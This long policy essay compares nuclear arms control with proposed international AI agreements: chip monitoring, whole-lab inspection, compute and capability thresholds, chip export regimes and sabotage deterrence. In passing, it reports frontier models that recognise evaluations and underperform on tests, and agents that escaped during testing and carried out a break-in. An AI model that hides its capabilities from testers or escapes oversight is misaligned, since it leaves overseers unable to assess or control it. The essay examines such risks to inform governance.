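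The draft lets countries keep their chips and continue running existing models. This makes the agreement more attractive to join, but a country that withdrew would already have everything it needed to start training. Destroying the chips and closing the chip factories would lengthen the breakout time, the time a country would need to start training after withdrawing, to perhaps a decade. Scher and colleagues think the benefits of existing AI justify a shorter breakout time, provided that inspectors can monitor the chips continuously and governments act quickly on the inspectors' findings. Because breakout would be faster, the draft also allows the Council to cap yearly chip production.

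### Whole-lab inspection

Choussat and Khoja propose putting inspectors in AI companies as well as data centres. The United States and China would each send inspectors to work alongside staff at the other's leading AI companies. The inspectors could read internal messages, work logs, code and records of computer use, but could not change anything. Choussat and Khoja compare this access to that of a company's head of information security, without the power to operate its systems.

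Much of the evidence an inspector would need already exists. A company has to know which team is using its chips, and it keeps experiment results because its researchers need them. According to Choussat and Khoja, most AI companies also record employees' screens and keystrokes, partly to produce training data. An inspector could start with the jobs that use the most compute, read their code and ask the people responsible what the jobs were for.

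Inspecting AI development would allow finer rules than a limit on FLOP. Choussat and Khoja's first concern is AI that designs better AI with little human involvement. Inspectors could check how much compute a company gives to its own AI agents, limit how long the agents work unsupervised, and make sure a person approves each new training run. The two countries could also restrict post-training, the stage after a model has learned to predict text, allowing work on medicine or resistance to misuse but blocking large gains in general ability.

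Dan Hendrycks, who in 2025 considered a voluntary moratorium impossible to verify, now supports whole-lab inspection. Choussat and Khoja credit the premise to him.

The plan is persuasive for known companies, because hundreds of people work on a frontier model and it would be hard to run a large secret project in the same offices as the inspectors. But reading these companies' logs would not reveal a laboratory that neither government had disclosed. The plan depends on chip accounting to rule out such laboratories, so uncertainty about old and smuggled chips weakens it too.

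Inspectors would also have to decide what the work they saw was for. An experiment that makes a model follow instructions more reliably may make it both safer and more capable. Choussat and Khoja would let such work continue if it didn't greatly increase capability, but rival governments could easily disagree about what counts as a great increase. If an IAEA inspector weighs a container and finds 2 kg less plutonium than the operator declared, both sides can measure it again. Since Iraq, the agency has also had to judge whether a country's activities fit its explanations. Disputes over those judgements tend to become political, and whole-lab inspectors would have to make similar judgements every day.

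### Training, use and small experiments

Inspectors under either design would have to distinguish training from ordinary use. In training, thousands of chips repeatedly share corrections to the same weights, so they need very fast links. Once a model is finished, a small group of chips can run it and answer users without exchanging data with other groups. Scher and colleagues suggest that slower cables between groups could therefore make large-scale training impractical while still allowing a data centre to serve customers. Power use and network traffic would provide further evidence of whether chips were being used for training.

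The distinction between training a model and running it for customers depends on the methods used in 2025. Reinforcement learning already blurs it, because the model spends much of its training producing answers, as it would for a customer. Inspectors of enrichment plants face a similar but simpler problem. The same centrifuges can make reactor fuel or bomb material, but an inspector can take a sample of the product and measure its proportion of uranium-235.

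Watching for new training may not be enough. Scher and colleagues find it much easier to check that nobody is training a new model than to check that an existing one is not doing dangerous work, such as research towards superintelligence. They could set the second problem aside in August 2025 because existing models did not seem to them capable enough to contribute much. A year later, Choussat and Khoja made AI research by AI the first thing their inspectors would restrict. If Choussat and Khoja are right about the danger, MIRI's plan would now need the more intrusive checks it was meant to avoid.

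Inspection is also harder when computing is spread over many sites. Scher and colleagues count chips in different buildings as one cluster if they work together on a task, but an inspector has to know about all the sites to add them up. They also want to restrict research into training across distant sites, because progress would weaken every check based on the size of a building. Nuclear programmes can use several sites too, but they must move uranium between them, whereas data centres exchange only data.

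Small experiments pose the hardest problem, because a researcher with a few chips can discover a method that makes large clusters unnecessary. Scher and colleagues assume that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year, though later estimates are closer to sixfold. Sixteen H100s would need two years to complete a 10²⁴ FLOP training run today. After one year of progress, they could match its result in eight months at the threefold rate, or four months at the sixfold rate. A single discovery, such as the transformer, can also reduce the compute needed suddenly.

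Scher and colleagues conclude that governments must restrict the research itself. Their draft covers research on better ways to train general-purpose models, training across scattered sites, and improvements in AI chips. The technical body would classify each topic as banned or as controlled, meaning that researchers could pursue it under supervision. Nobody could fund, publish or teach banned research. Work on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, would remain unrestricted. To enforce the restrictions, governments would interview researchers, protect whistleblowers and use their intelligence services. Scher and colleagues think enforcement is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills.

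This goes well beyond what the IAEA does. The agency does not track everyone who studies nuclear physics at university, because they would still need plutonium to build a weapon. In AI, the evidence of a violation would often be a conversation or a few pages of code, and there is no sharp line between a better medical model and a better general one. Scher and colleagues admit that governments could abuse the power to track researchers, but argue that a company or government in sole control of a superintelligence would threaten freedom more. That argument will convince only readers who think such a system is coming.

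### What inspectors would learn

An inspector who can tell what a developer is doing will usually learn how the developer does it. Choussat and Khoja argue that companies can't keep their methods from foreign governments anyway, because staff change jobs and share results widely inside the company, and spies and hackers have many ways to get in.

Stealing a lab's secrets takes time and yields an incomplete picture, whereas an inspector with access to the whole lab could read everything. Secrecy about methods also does much to keep a leader ahead. As long as the agreement held, equal knowledge might do little harm, since neither country could use it to build a bigger system. If the agreement collapsed, the two countries would begin the next race nearly level, which Stafford and colleagues found especially dangerous. Scher and colleagues list the loss of America's lead and the leak of sensitive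 information among the drawbacks of their own plan.

Choussat and Khoja point out that American and Soviet, then Russian, inspectors entered each other's military bases for more than two decades to count warheads. The precedent supports their argument on access, since those bases were at least as sensitive as an AI company. The host could cover the warheads, which hid their design but still let inspectors count them. The IAEA reached a similar compromise for centrifuge plants in the early 1980s, when operators agreed to short unannounced visits that kept the details of the machines hidden. The warhead precedent is weaker on protecting AI secrets, because inspectors cannot judge the purpose of code without seeing it.

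Military computing would be harder to inspect, because armies and intelligence agencies have large data centres that may have nothing to do with AI, and they will not want foreigners inside. The MIRI draft allows more automated monitoring and less physical access at such places. That may be the only arrangement those agencies would accept, but monitoring of the most sensitive sites would then depend on the least mature technology. Until on-chip monitoring is good enough, the draft's fallback is to switch off AI hardware that inspectors cannot verify, and no military would readily agree to that.

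### Models that can recognise a test

Inspectors could also examine the finished models. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) compares six cases of AI governance, from sentencing software used by judges to the voluntary commitments of frontier developers. When a company hides how a simple program works, a court can order it to disclose the method, and any trained statistician can then check it. Recent frontier models are harder to check because they can detect when they are being evaluated and change their behaviour. Rost argues that full access to the weights and training records does not solve this, because people cannot yet predict a model's behaviour from either. He rated all six cases himself and presents the pattern he found as a hypothesis, but the problem with testing doesn't depend on his ratings.

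A model's underperformance on tests matters most for rules based on capability. Under whole-lab inspection, officials would measure how much post-training had improved a model and could block its release if the gain was too large. If the model did worse on the test than it could elsewhere, they would approve something more capable than they intended. Choussat and Khoja also suggest that inspectors could search the company's records using either the company's own AI agents or outside AI systems that the inspectors trust. Some such help seems unavoidable given the volume of logs, but the inspectors would then need grounds for trusting the AI that does the searching as well.

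Nuclear operators may lie to inspectors, but measuring plutonium does not change its mass, whereas an AI model may behave differently when it is tested. A limit on training compute partly avoids this problem because inspectors can count FLOP without relying on the model's behaviour, although FLOP are only a rough guide to what a model can do.

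## Separating permitted from forbidden uses

Inspectors also need to know which activities are forbidden. *Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda and McKeon, 2026) observes that people who borrow from nuclear verification often confuse two kinds of inspection. In arms control, rivals check that each is keeping to the limits they agreed on. The IAEA checks that a civilian nuclear programme is civilian, which it can do only because governments roughly agree on what a civilian programme looks like. An IAEA for AI would need a similar agreement about which uses of AI are permitted.

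Many critics think nobody could write a rule that separates permitted from forbidden uses of AI. Nuclear technology has few large civilian uses, and a country that wants a bomb usually has to do things that a power company doesn't. But the same AI model can write software, teach algebra and help an attacker.

### The dual-use argument

Klyman and Piliero argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 2024 that nonproliferation is much easier when civil and military programmes are distinct. A country can run power reactors on imported fuel without enriching uranium to bomb grade or extracting plutonium, and they say the United States pursues energy deals with nearly 50 countries on that basis. AI models have no comparable division between peaceful and harmful uses, since a system that helps chemists design a drug could also help a terrorist make a neurotoxin.

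The claim that extracting plutonium has no peaceful purpose is overstated, since France extracts it from spent fuel and uses it as fuel in power stations. But inspectors can at least identify the extraction process and ask what it is for.

Horowitz and Kahn make a broader case in a 2025 AI Frontiers article, based on generality, excludability and strategic value. They note that nuclear power supplies less than 10 percent of the world's energy, and that the most important geopolitical use of nuclear technology is in weapons. AI, by contrast, has uses throughout the economy, and even armies will mostly use it for things other than weapons, such as supporting decisions. They take seriously the fear that AI could teach unskilled people to make weapons of mass destruction, but were unsure in 2025 whether the risk was real. They add that having more physics PhDs also makes it easier for a country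 to build such weapons, but nobody regulates physics degrees as if they were weapons.

That comparison leaves out speed. A physicist takes years to train and can refuse to help, whereas a developer can release a model to millions of people in a day. The risk is already real for cyberattacks, at least, since GLM-5.3 has turned Firefox's security fixes into working attacks.

Horowitz and Kahn's argument about strategic value bears directly on where to draw a line between uses, while their point about excludability concerns chips more than uses. Even one old, crude nuclear weapon changes how other governments treat its owner, so the obvious place to draw the line is just before the first weapon. Horowitz and Kahn compare AI to engines and electricity, whose value rises gradually with performance. A country held just below an AI threshold would lose little. If slightly older open models are good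 enough for most businesses, armies and criminals, limits on frontier models would not affect most consequential uses.

They allow that superintelligence might be an exception, because it could give its creator a lasting advantage and make AI's value more like a bomb's, though they call the concept ambiguous and unproven. People who hold the successor view expect roughly this kind of break, so they have no reason to accept the argument from gradual value, but they still have to say where the break will come.

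The lack of a natural cutoff is also a weaker objection than it seems. Governments limit drivers' speed and blood alcohol even though the danger rises gradually. They can do so because everyone agrees on how to measure speed and blood alcohol.

### How clear the nuclear line is

Most power reactors use uranium enriched to between 3 and 5 percent uranium-235, while weapon designers prefer about 90 percent. Most of the work of reaching 90 percent is already done by the time uranium is enriched enough for a reactor. Natural uranium contains about 139 atoms of uranium-238 for each atom of uranium-235. At 4 percent enrichment the ratio is 24 to 1, so the plant has removed 115 of those 139 atoms. To reach 90 percent, it has to remove only about 24 more.

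The effort, in separative work units, follows from two formulas:

separative work = P × V(product) + W × V(waste) − F × V(feed)

V(x) = (2x − 1) × ln(x ÷ (1 − x))

Here P, W and F are the masses of product, waste and feed in kilograms, and x is the share of uranium-235 in each. The table applies the formula to 25 kg of uranium-235 at 90 percent, which takes about 5,400 units. It assumes the waste contains 0.3 percent uranium-235 and the plant reuses anything left over at the natural concentration. The last column is for about 6,000 early Iranian centrifuges and leaves out the time needed to rearrange them.

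| Enrichment reached | Share of the work done | Time left to reach 90 percent |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 percent (natural) | None | 1 year |
| 3 percent | 69 percent | 16 weeks |
| 4 percent | 74 percent | 13 weeks |
| 5 percent | 78 percent | 12 weeks |
| 20 percent | 92 percent | 4 weeks |
| 60 percent | 98 percent | 1 week |

A country that makes only reactor fuel has done about three-quarters of the enrichment work for a bomb. One bomb would require roughly 750 kg of uranium enriched to 4 percent as starting material, and a large power reactor takes in about 20 tonnes of fuel a year. A country can therefore get very close to a bomb without crossing any agreed line, which undermines Horowitz and Kahn's view that a country either has nuclear weapons or lacks them.

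In *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, the historian Elisabeth Röhrlich argues that nuclear technology did not come with a fixed line between permitted and forbidden uses. She writes that most proliferation crises were disputes about where the line lay, and that governments adopted the controls they could agree on, which were not always the most reliable.

Iran fits her account. The United States once demanded that Iran stop enriching uranium, while Iran said its treaty right to peaceful nuclear energy covered enrichment. Their 2015 compromise, which five other countries joined, capped enrichment at 3.67 percent for 15 years and limited Iran's stock of enriched uranium to about a quarter of what one bomb would require. After the United States left the deal, Iran began enriching to 60 percent. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear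 Landscape* (2026) notes that American and Israeli attacks on Iran's nuclear plants have not ended the dispute.

Governments have disagreed even about whether a nuclear explosion can be peaceful. India called its 1974 test a "peaceful nuclear explosion", and Article V of the NPT had promised to share the benefits of such explosions, which engineers at the time hoped to use for mining and digging canals. The treaty also lets a non-nuclear-weapon state fuel submarines with enriched uranium, because it forbids nuclear explosives but not every military use of nuclear material.

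Negotiators sometimes dropped a ban they couldn't verify. Daley recalls in *Proving the Negative* (2026) that in early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year under a complete ban on nuclear tests, while the United States wanted seven. Seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, and each number was a political judgement about how much doubt to accept. The treaty signed that year left underground tests legal.

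Röhrlich is right that physics did not settle where to set the limit on uranium enrichment, but it did give negotiators a scale. American and Iranian officials could argue over 3.67 or 5 percent knowing that an inspector's reading of a sample would be the same for both sides. Anyone proposing a limit for AI first has to find a way to measure what it would restrict.

### Four candidate lines for AI

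The table compares four ways to separate permitted from forbidden AI.

| Line | What it would catch | What it would wrongly restrict | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | The largest new training runs | Large models with harmless purposes | Efficient, fine-tuned or distilled models |
| Measured dangerous capability | Any model with a given skill, whatever its size | Defenders and scientists who need the same skill | Skills that nobody tested or that the model hid |
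| Autonomy in AI research | AI systems that design their successors | Safety research and some ordinary coding | People who misuse a finished model |
| Type of user | Anonymous customers and hostile organisations | Foreign staff, students and small firms | Approved users who turn out to be dangerous, and anyone with downloaded weights |

Compute comes closest to a common scale, and the EU's AI Act already sets a legal threshold for it. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must then assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes a recommendation to raise the threshold to 10²⁶, and finds that regulators have no independent technical way to check the compute that developers report. If the rule wrongly covers a harmless project, the developer has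 to do some paperwork. Belfield thinks such a burden is acceptable because only a few companies can do frontier training runs, and only once or twice a year.

A wrongly placed ban would do much more harm, and its advocates disagree widely about where to put one. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements. The four that specify a ban set it between 10²⁴ and 10²⁷ FLOP, a thousandfold range. The lowest threshold, in MIRI's draft, would have outlawed dozens of existing models, while the highest is at least ten times the compute that most of Anthropic's 2026 models used.

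Developers can also stay under a compute threshold without losing much capability. *Beyond Training* (2026) lists several methods, such as fine-tuning a smaller model or spending more compute when the model answers. In its example, a capability that would normally take 10²⁶ FLOP of training might take only 10²⁴ if the model makes many attempts at each question. The paper seems right to conclude that compute thresholds are useful for choosing which models to examine but can't govern what happens after training.

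OpenAI's chief scientist has proposed limits based on pretraining loss, which might track ability better. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) think such limits would help, but less than other ways of slowing AI development. They point out that someone could surely build an extremely capable model that never uses the letter Z. It would predict ordinary text badly, so its high loss would make it look weaker than it was.

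Capability tests come closer to measuring the harm itself, and they work best when few people have a legitimate need for the skill being tested. A limit on detailed help with making dangerous viruses would inconvenience some virologists and vaccine developers, who could apply for access, but a similar limit on help with finding software flaws would affect everyone who maintains software. In the dispute over Fable 5, the worrying behaviour included identifying vulnerabilities, which defenders also pay for. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* therefore recommends that governments and companies develop safeguards together so that cyber capabilities "can be shared broadly". Under this approach, the company judges each request instead of the model as a whole, and has to guess what the user intends.

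Rules based on a model's capabilities also give developers a reason not to find those capabilities. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* reports that Anthropic revised its safety policy in February 2026 partly for this reason. Under the old version, the company had an incentive not to declare that a model had reached a higher threshold, because doing so could trigger very costly safeguards or even a pause. Outside testers would reduce that problem, but not the problem of models behaving differently in tests.

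Drawing the line at autonomous AI research fits the successor view best and could leave customers almost unaffected. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) imagine a company that cuts research on more capable models from 66 percent of its compute to 20 percent while using 51 percent to serve customers. They admit that this research is hard to define precisely. To close loopholes, they count any work that makes models more capable, even if it also makes them safer, so their line would deliberately restrict some safety research. They think thorough audits could keep the error to about 6 percent even under strong pressure to cheat.

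Measuring how much research AI does by itself is harder than adding up chip-hours. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes to publish such a figure. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR considered most informative, to avoid helping competitors. A rival government would be unlikely to accept a limit on such research if it could see so little of the evidence.

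The NPT treats five countries differently from the rest, which is a precedent for regulating AI by user instead of by model. The June 2026 order on Fable 5 sorted users by nationality, so it covered Anthropic's own foreign employees but not American criminals. Checking customers' work and employers would be more sensible. *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) cites the argument that nuclear weapons have no equivalent to the public release of a general-purpose capability, where the harm comes later from individual users. A developer can screen those users only while it hosts the model, and screening would not have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, which OpenAI's own agents carried out.

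### What mistakes would cost

More than a billion people now use AI, so even a small error rate affects many of them. Suppose they make a billion requests a day and one in a million comes from someone planning serious harm. A filter catches 99 percent of those and wrongly blocks 0.1 percent of the others:

harmful requests blocked = 1,000 × 0.99 = 990

harmless requests blocked ≈ 1 billion × 0.001 = 1 million

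The filter would stop about a thousand innocent requests for every dangerous one. If its false alarm rate were 5 percent, the IAEA's ceiling, it would stop 50 million innocent requests a day. At the same rate, the agency's nearly 3,000 field verifications in 2025 would have produced about 150 false alarms, and the agency could have investigated each one.

Withdrawing a whole model harms each affected person more. If 100 million people used it for work and each lost an hour a week, the loss would equal the working time of 2.5 million full-time employees. But most would switch to the next best model and might lose much less than an hour. Here Horowitz and Kahn's argument about gradual value supports the case for controls, because if last year's model is nearly as good, delaying this year's does little harm to ordinary users. A rule fixed at a set level of skill would do more harm every year,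 as that skill spread to the cheap models everyone uses.

### Rules for conduct

Horowitz and Kahn would mostly regulate AI's applications rather than the technology itself. Governments already have rules for consumer products, bank loans and weapons testing, and could update them for AI. Internationally, Horowitz and Kahn prefer bodies such as the International Civil Aviation Organization, whose standards governments apply when they certify aircraft and license pilots, and the International Telecommunication Union, which coordinates the use of radio frequencies. These bodies help people use a widely available technology safely without deciding who may have it. A hospital regulator could approve a model for reading scans without assessing its abilities in chemistry.

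Klyman and Piliero would also restrict what governments do with AI. In 2015 the United States and China pledged not to steal intellectual property through cyberattacks, although neither could stop the other from acquiring the tools. Klyman and Piliero suggest a similar pledge on influence operations. They also point to the American-Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement, which restricted dangerous manoeuvres rather than the ships themselves, as a model for giving notice of AI accidents or large training runs. Such promises are hard to enforce, and by 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking the 2015 pledge.

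Rules for conduct fit the normal-technology view, but they offer less protection against a system that escapes during testing, as OpenAI's agents did. Horowitz and Kahn's list includes one body whose approach could also cover testing, the US Food and Drug Administration. Afina and Lewis (2023), in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, also recommend it as a model, with staged releases, audits and risk assessments. A drug company needs the agency's clearance before testing a new drug on people, as well as before selling it. Under the same rule, an AI developer would need permission before letting a new agent access the internet, even in an internal test.

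## What states gain by joining and lose by cheating

A rule about testing AI agents would protect other countries only if every government with a leading developer adopted it. Nobody can force a government to adopt it, so each one has to expect to gain more by joining than by staying out.

### Why most countries joined the NPT

States joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty partly to get access to civilian nuclear technology. A country that wanted a power reactor, or isotopes for its hospitals, usually had to buy from one of a few exporters. Since 1992, the Nuclear Suppliers Group has asked most buyers to put all their nuclear material under safeguards first.

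Promises of protection also mattered, though few were as strong as the American ones to West Germany and Japan. Ukraine got much less when it joined the NPT in 1994 and agreed to give up the Soviet warheads on its territory. Russia, the United States and Britain pledged to respect its borders, but nobody promised to defend them militarily. Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and launched a full invasion in 2022.

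Many governments also wanted proof that their neighbours would not build nuclear weapons. Brazil and Argentina both ran secretive nuclear programmes in the 1970s and 1980s, and each feared being the one without a bomb. In 1991 they set up a joint agency to inspect each other's plants, and by 1998 both had joined the NPT.

An AI treaty would have less to offer most countries than the nuclear treaty does, because their citizens can already use AI products and download open-weight models. The main thing it could add is large numbers of the best chips. The equivalent of a nuclear security guarantee might be a promise to share the newest defensive models with a member under attack. But the US government cut off foreign access to Fable 5 within hours in June 2026, so a cautious government would want some defences it could run itself.

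A neighbour's abstention would also matter less for AI than it did for nuclear weapons. Argentina worried about Brazil's nuclear programme, but few countries have a neighbour that is about to train a frontier model. Kenya or Chile would mostly want assurance that the United States and China will neither lose control of a system nor use one to dominate everybody else. Only those two countries can give that assurance, by accepting limits themselves.

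### An NPT for chips

In a paper he wrote in 2024 and posted online in 2025, Belfield proposes two institutions modeled on nuclear governance. An International AI Agency would write safety standards, check that developers follow them and help members benefit from AI, much as the IAEA inspects and promotes nuclear energy. Under a Secure Chips Agreement, members would refuse to export large numbers of top AI chips to any country that did not comply with the agency's standards.

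| Country | What it would get | On what terms |
|---|---|---|
| A member in compliance | Large numbers of the best chips, and possibly help with skills and computing infrastructure | It regulates frontier training at home, follows the agency's standards and tracks its chips |
| A country that stays out or breaks the rules | Ordinary chips, but no large stock of the best ones | Members reassess it if it comes into compliance |
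| The chip suppliers (the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea) | The same chips, plus a say in who else may buy them | They accept the standards and turn away buyers who don't comply |
| China | Probably no place in the agency at first, but a way to earn access to chips | It gives assurances that others can verify |

The terms for access to models are less definite. The agency would promote access, and members might run joint projects that use AI for public goods.

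Belfield would start with a registry where as few as six companies, including Nvidia and TSMC, would report chip transfers. Random audits would follow, then security features built into the chips. Members would withhold chips from outsiders only in the last phase. He expects this to take years or decades, and notes that the IAEA had no model agreement on inspections until thirteen years after its founding.

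The plan improves on the NPT in one respect, because the new agency would inspect the companies doing frontier training, most of which are American. The authority that OpenAI proposed in 2023 would do the same. The companies' governments might eventually have to approve each large training run in advance.

Later events have weakened two of Belfield's replies to critics. He answered the objection that chip controls encourage smuggling by saying that existing controls already did so and that most assessments found the leakage small. Later estimates of smuggling into China are large. He also argued that the agreement would not provoke China further, because the controls of the time cut it off from advanced chips entirely and his plan offered a way to regain access. The United States has since offered China H200 chips without requiring safety standards in return, so it has less to bargain with.

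### Two classes of state

Critics call the NPT unfair because it allows only some countries to have a dangerous capability, and Belfield concedes that they could say the same of his agreement. He expects large chip buyers such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates to resent it.

The NPT addressed this complaint in Article VI, in which the five nuclear-weapon states promised to negotiate towards disarmament. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) calls this exchange the treaty's "grand bargain" and finds it under severe strain. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals, expired in February 2026 with no replacement, and China is building up its forces.

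Diplomats from 130 states met in New York for four weeks in spring 2026 to review the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). On 22 May they gave up on an agreed document, making this the third review conference in a row to end without one. The main obstacle, according to *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026), was a line stating that Iran could never seek, develop or acquire nuclear weapons. American delegates insisted on keeping the line. Iran rejected it, and objected that the draft no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear plants.

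The five nuclear-weapon states disagreed on much else but worked together to remove their own commitments from the draft. The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) lists what was cut or weakened, including references to the urgency of disarmament, a successor to New START and pledges not to use nuclear weapons first. The remaining text called for "constructive dialogue". The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, said afterwards that it was wrong for the five to assume others would keep their promises if the five did not keep theirs.

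The conference is only weak evidence that the two-class bargain is collapsing. Delegates disagreed over Iran, as they had in 2022 over a Russian-occupied nuclear plant in Ukraine and in 2015 over a proposed conference on the Middle East. No country has left the NPT in protest at the slow pace of disarmament. Kimball (2026), in *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT*, finds that governments still strongly support the treaty in words but do little to follow through. Chatham House considers the treaty's record on preventing proliferation impressive.

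A regime that let some countries build frontier AI and barred the rest would probably meet more resistance than the NPT did. Most NPT members gave up a weapon they had no plans to build, and they kept access to civilian nuclear power. A country that gave up frontier AI could lose income as well as military strength and fall further behind every year.

A ceiling that also bound the leaders would be fairer to the followers, but the leaders would give up some of their advantage. NIPP (2026), an American defence policy institute, argues that because China is behind in models and hardware, it gains by slowing everyone else down while it speeds up. This is a reasonable worry about any common ceiling, because a follower can keep advancing until it reaches the limit too. Someone who holds the successor view might accept that loss, since the leader would be giving up only an advantage it couldn't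 safely use.

### Governments promise, companies build

The states that signed the NPT as nuclear powers owned their warheads, but private companies own most frontier models. A government that signed an AI treaty would therefore be making promises about firms it does not run. Governments have managed to do this with nuclear power, where private utilities operate many of the world's reactors under safeguards. But AI companies, unlike utilities, decide how powerful the next generation of the technology will be.

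Gibbons compares the heads of AI companies with the American president, who alone can order a nuclear launch. She writes that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic can each release a model that others may later use to cause harm on the scale of millions of deaths, though neither can kill that many people in half an hour. Members of Congress have proposed limits on the president's power to use nuclear weapons first, and some other nuclear-armed countries require more than one person to agree to a launch. She finds the analogy helpful as a warning against giving one person so much power.

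Her comparison is a good argument for a second signature on important releases. It fits less well on timing, because a president may have minutes to decide, while a company prepares a release over weeks or months, which gives officials time to step in. A second signature would not have helped with the Hugging Face break-in, because nobody had decided to release anything.

Private ownership also changes the penalties. Sanctions on a country hurt people who had no say in the cheating, whereas a regulator can fine one company or take away its chips. But a government may not want to punish a company whose success makes the country stronger. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), a critique of the deterrence plan in *Superintelligence Strategy*, raises the possibility that governments will let companies continue for fear of hurting their own chance to win.

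According to Perry World House, commercial development gives negotiators one advantage because companies' standards and testing practices are already partly public. An agreement can refer to them more easily than to those of a secret military programme.

### What happened to North Korea and Iran

Suppose a state gains G if it cheats successfully and loses L if inspectors catch it, and the chance of detection is p. Cheating pays on average if

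(1 − p) × G > p × L

In 2001, the IAEA used a high target of 90 percent and a low target of 20 percent for the probability of detection. At 90 percent, a penalty of one-ninth of the gain from cheating is enough to remove the temptation, but at 20 percent the penalty has to be four times the gain.

North Korea decided that it could bear the penalty. In January 2003 it announced that it would leave the NPT the next day. Article X requires three months' notice, but North Korea argued that it needed to give only one more day because it had suspended its 1993 notice with one day left. It tested its first bomb in October 2006 and its sixth and largest in September 2017. The Security Council responded with sanctions that by 2017 banned most of the country's main exports and capped its oil imports.

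Those sanctions made North Korea poorer without disarming it, and they have become harder to enforce. In 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the UN panel that monitored them. Flatoff and Kimball report that negotiators at the 2026 review conference dropped a paragraph on North Korea's weapons, apparently because Russia objected. Perry World House finds that North Korea shows no interest in slowing its work on missiles and other ways to deliver warheads.

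Iran stayed in the treaty, and other states attacked it. On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found it in breach of its safeguards agreement. Israel began bombing its nuclear sites the next day, and American aircraft struck three of them on 22 June. By the IAEA's estimate, Iran then had about 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60 percent. That contains

440 × 0.6 = 264 kg of uranium-235

or more than ten significant quantities, with nearly all the enrichment work for a bomb already done. The bombing badly damaged Iran's enrichment plants. But Iran then restricted inspections, and the IAEA could no longer confirm where the uranium was.

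The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February 2026. Iran's delegate told the review conference that the attack had killed 168 students in their classrooms. According to the United Nations, the American delegate complained that Iran was still denying the IAEA access and information. In November Perry World House judged that the effort to destroy Iran's nuclear facilities and force it to give up its programme through negotiation had not succeeded so far. Iran lost a great deal of equipment in the two wars and has not tested a bomb, but outsiders know less about its uranium than they did before.

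These two cases may show that a state is in most danger when it stops just short of building a bomb. Other governments could draw a more awkward lesson, that leaving the treaty is safer than staying in, since North Korea left, built bombs and has escaped attack, while Iran stayed and has been attacked. Iran was not a model member, however.

A further problem in AI is that the inequality assumes somebody can still punish a cheat after catching it, and a state that secretly built a superintelligence it could control might be too strong to punish. In *Agreement not to defect (alone) can mitigate loss of control risks*, Manheim (2026) proposes a public agreement to punish cheats by more than they gain. He adds that the agreement would include instructions for any future superintelligence on how to remedy the cheating that produced it. That would work only if the system gave more weight to the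 agreement than to the wishes of the people who broke it.

### Deterring a rival by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy*, by Hendrycks and colleagues, predicts that no great power will let a rival build superintelligence, because the system would endanger other states whether or not the rival kept control of it. States would threaten to sabotage any project that came too close, an arrangement the paper calls mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. The sabotage might start with a covert operation to degrade a training run and escalate to open cyberattacks, strikes on data centres and wider hostilities.

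The name echoes mutual assured destruction, the Cold War balance in which each side could destroy the other even after suffering a first strike. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses a simple model to explain why an AI race lacks that balance. Let V be the value of disarming a nuclear rival, π the chance that a first strike does so, D the damage from retaliation and I the initial cost. A first strike breaks even when

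πV − (1 − π)D − I = 0, or V = (I + (1 − π)D) ÷ π

If π is 0.1, D is 100 and I is 1, the prize has to be worth 910, and doubling D raises that to 1,810. Worse retaliation therefore makes both sides safer, because a state that does nothing survives. In an AI race, a state that does nothing may end up at the winner's mercy, or may be ruined along with the winner if the winner loses control of its AI. Fear of catastrophe therefore gives it much less reason to wait. MAIM would give it another reason to wait, by making a race likely to fail.

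Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, accept that MAIM works by preemption instead of retaliation, and compare it to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. They wrote before the second war, and the comparison now supports their critics' case at least as much as their own.

To time its sabotage well, a state has to know how far its rival has progressed. Hendrycks and Khoja think it can, because security at most AI companies is lax and frontier data centres are too large and hot to bury easily. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) counters that reliable observation is harder than MAIM's advocates acknowledge. The evidence since then favours the critics. METR found much of the evidence on AI's role in Anthropic's research ambiguous even with the company's cooperation, and a foreign spy would have less evidence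 to work with.

The red line is also unclear. Hendrycks and Khoja propose that states watch for an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems develop their successors entirely by themselves. MIRI objects that developers approach this point gradually, so no single step would clearly justify an attack. Once a recursion has begun, there may be little time left to respond. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, Wildeford argues that nuclear deterrence works partly because it has a clear red line, which MAIM lacks.

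Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a recursion would probably need months or years to produce superintelligence, and that a vague threat can still deter. American generals have never specified how destructive a cyberattack would have to be to provoke a nuclear response, yet nobody has taken down the American power grid. The example is less helpful than it looks because everyone would notice a blackout, whereas two governments could study the same laboratory and disagree about whether a recursion had begun. MIRI would draw the line much earlier, at the making of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres. That would make a breach easier for outsiders to see, but it would also delay some of AI's benefits.

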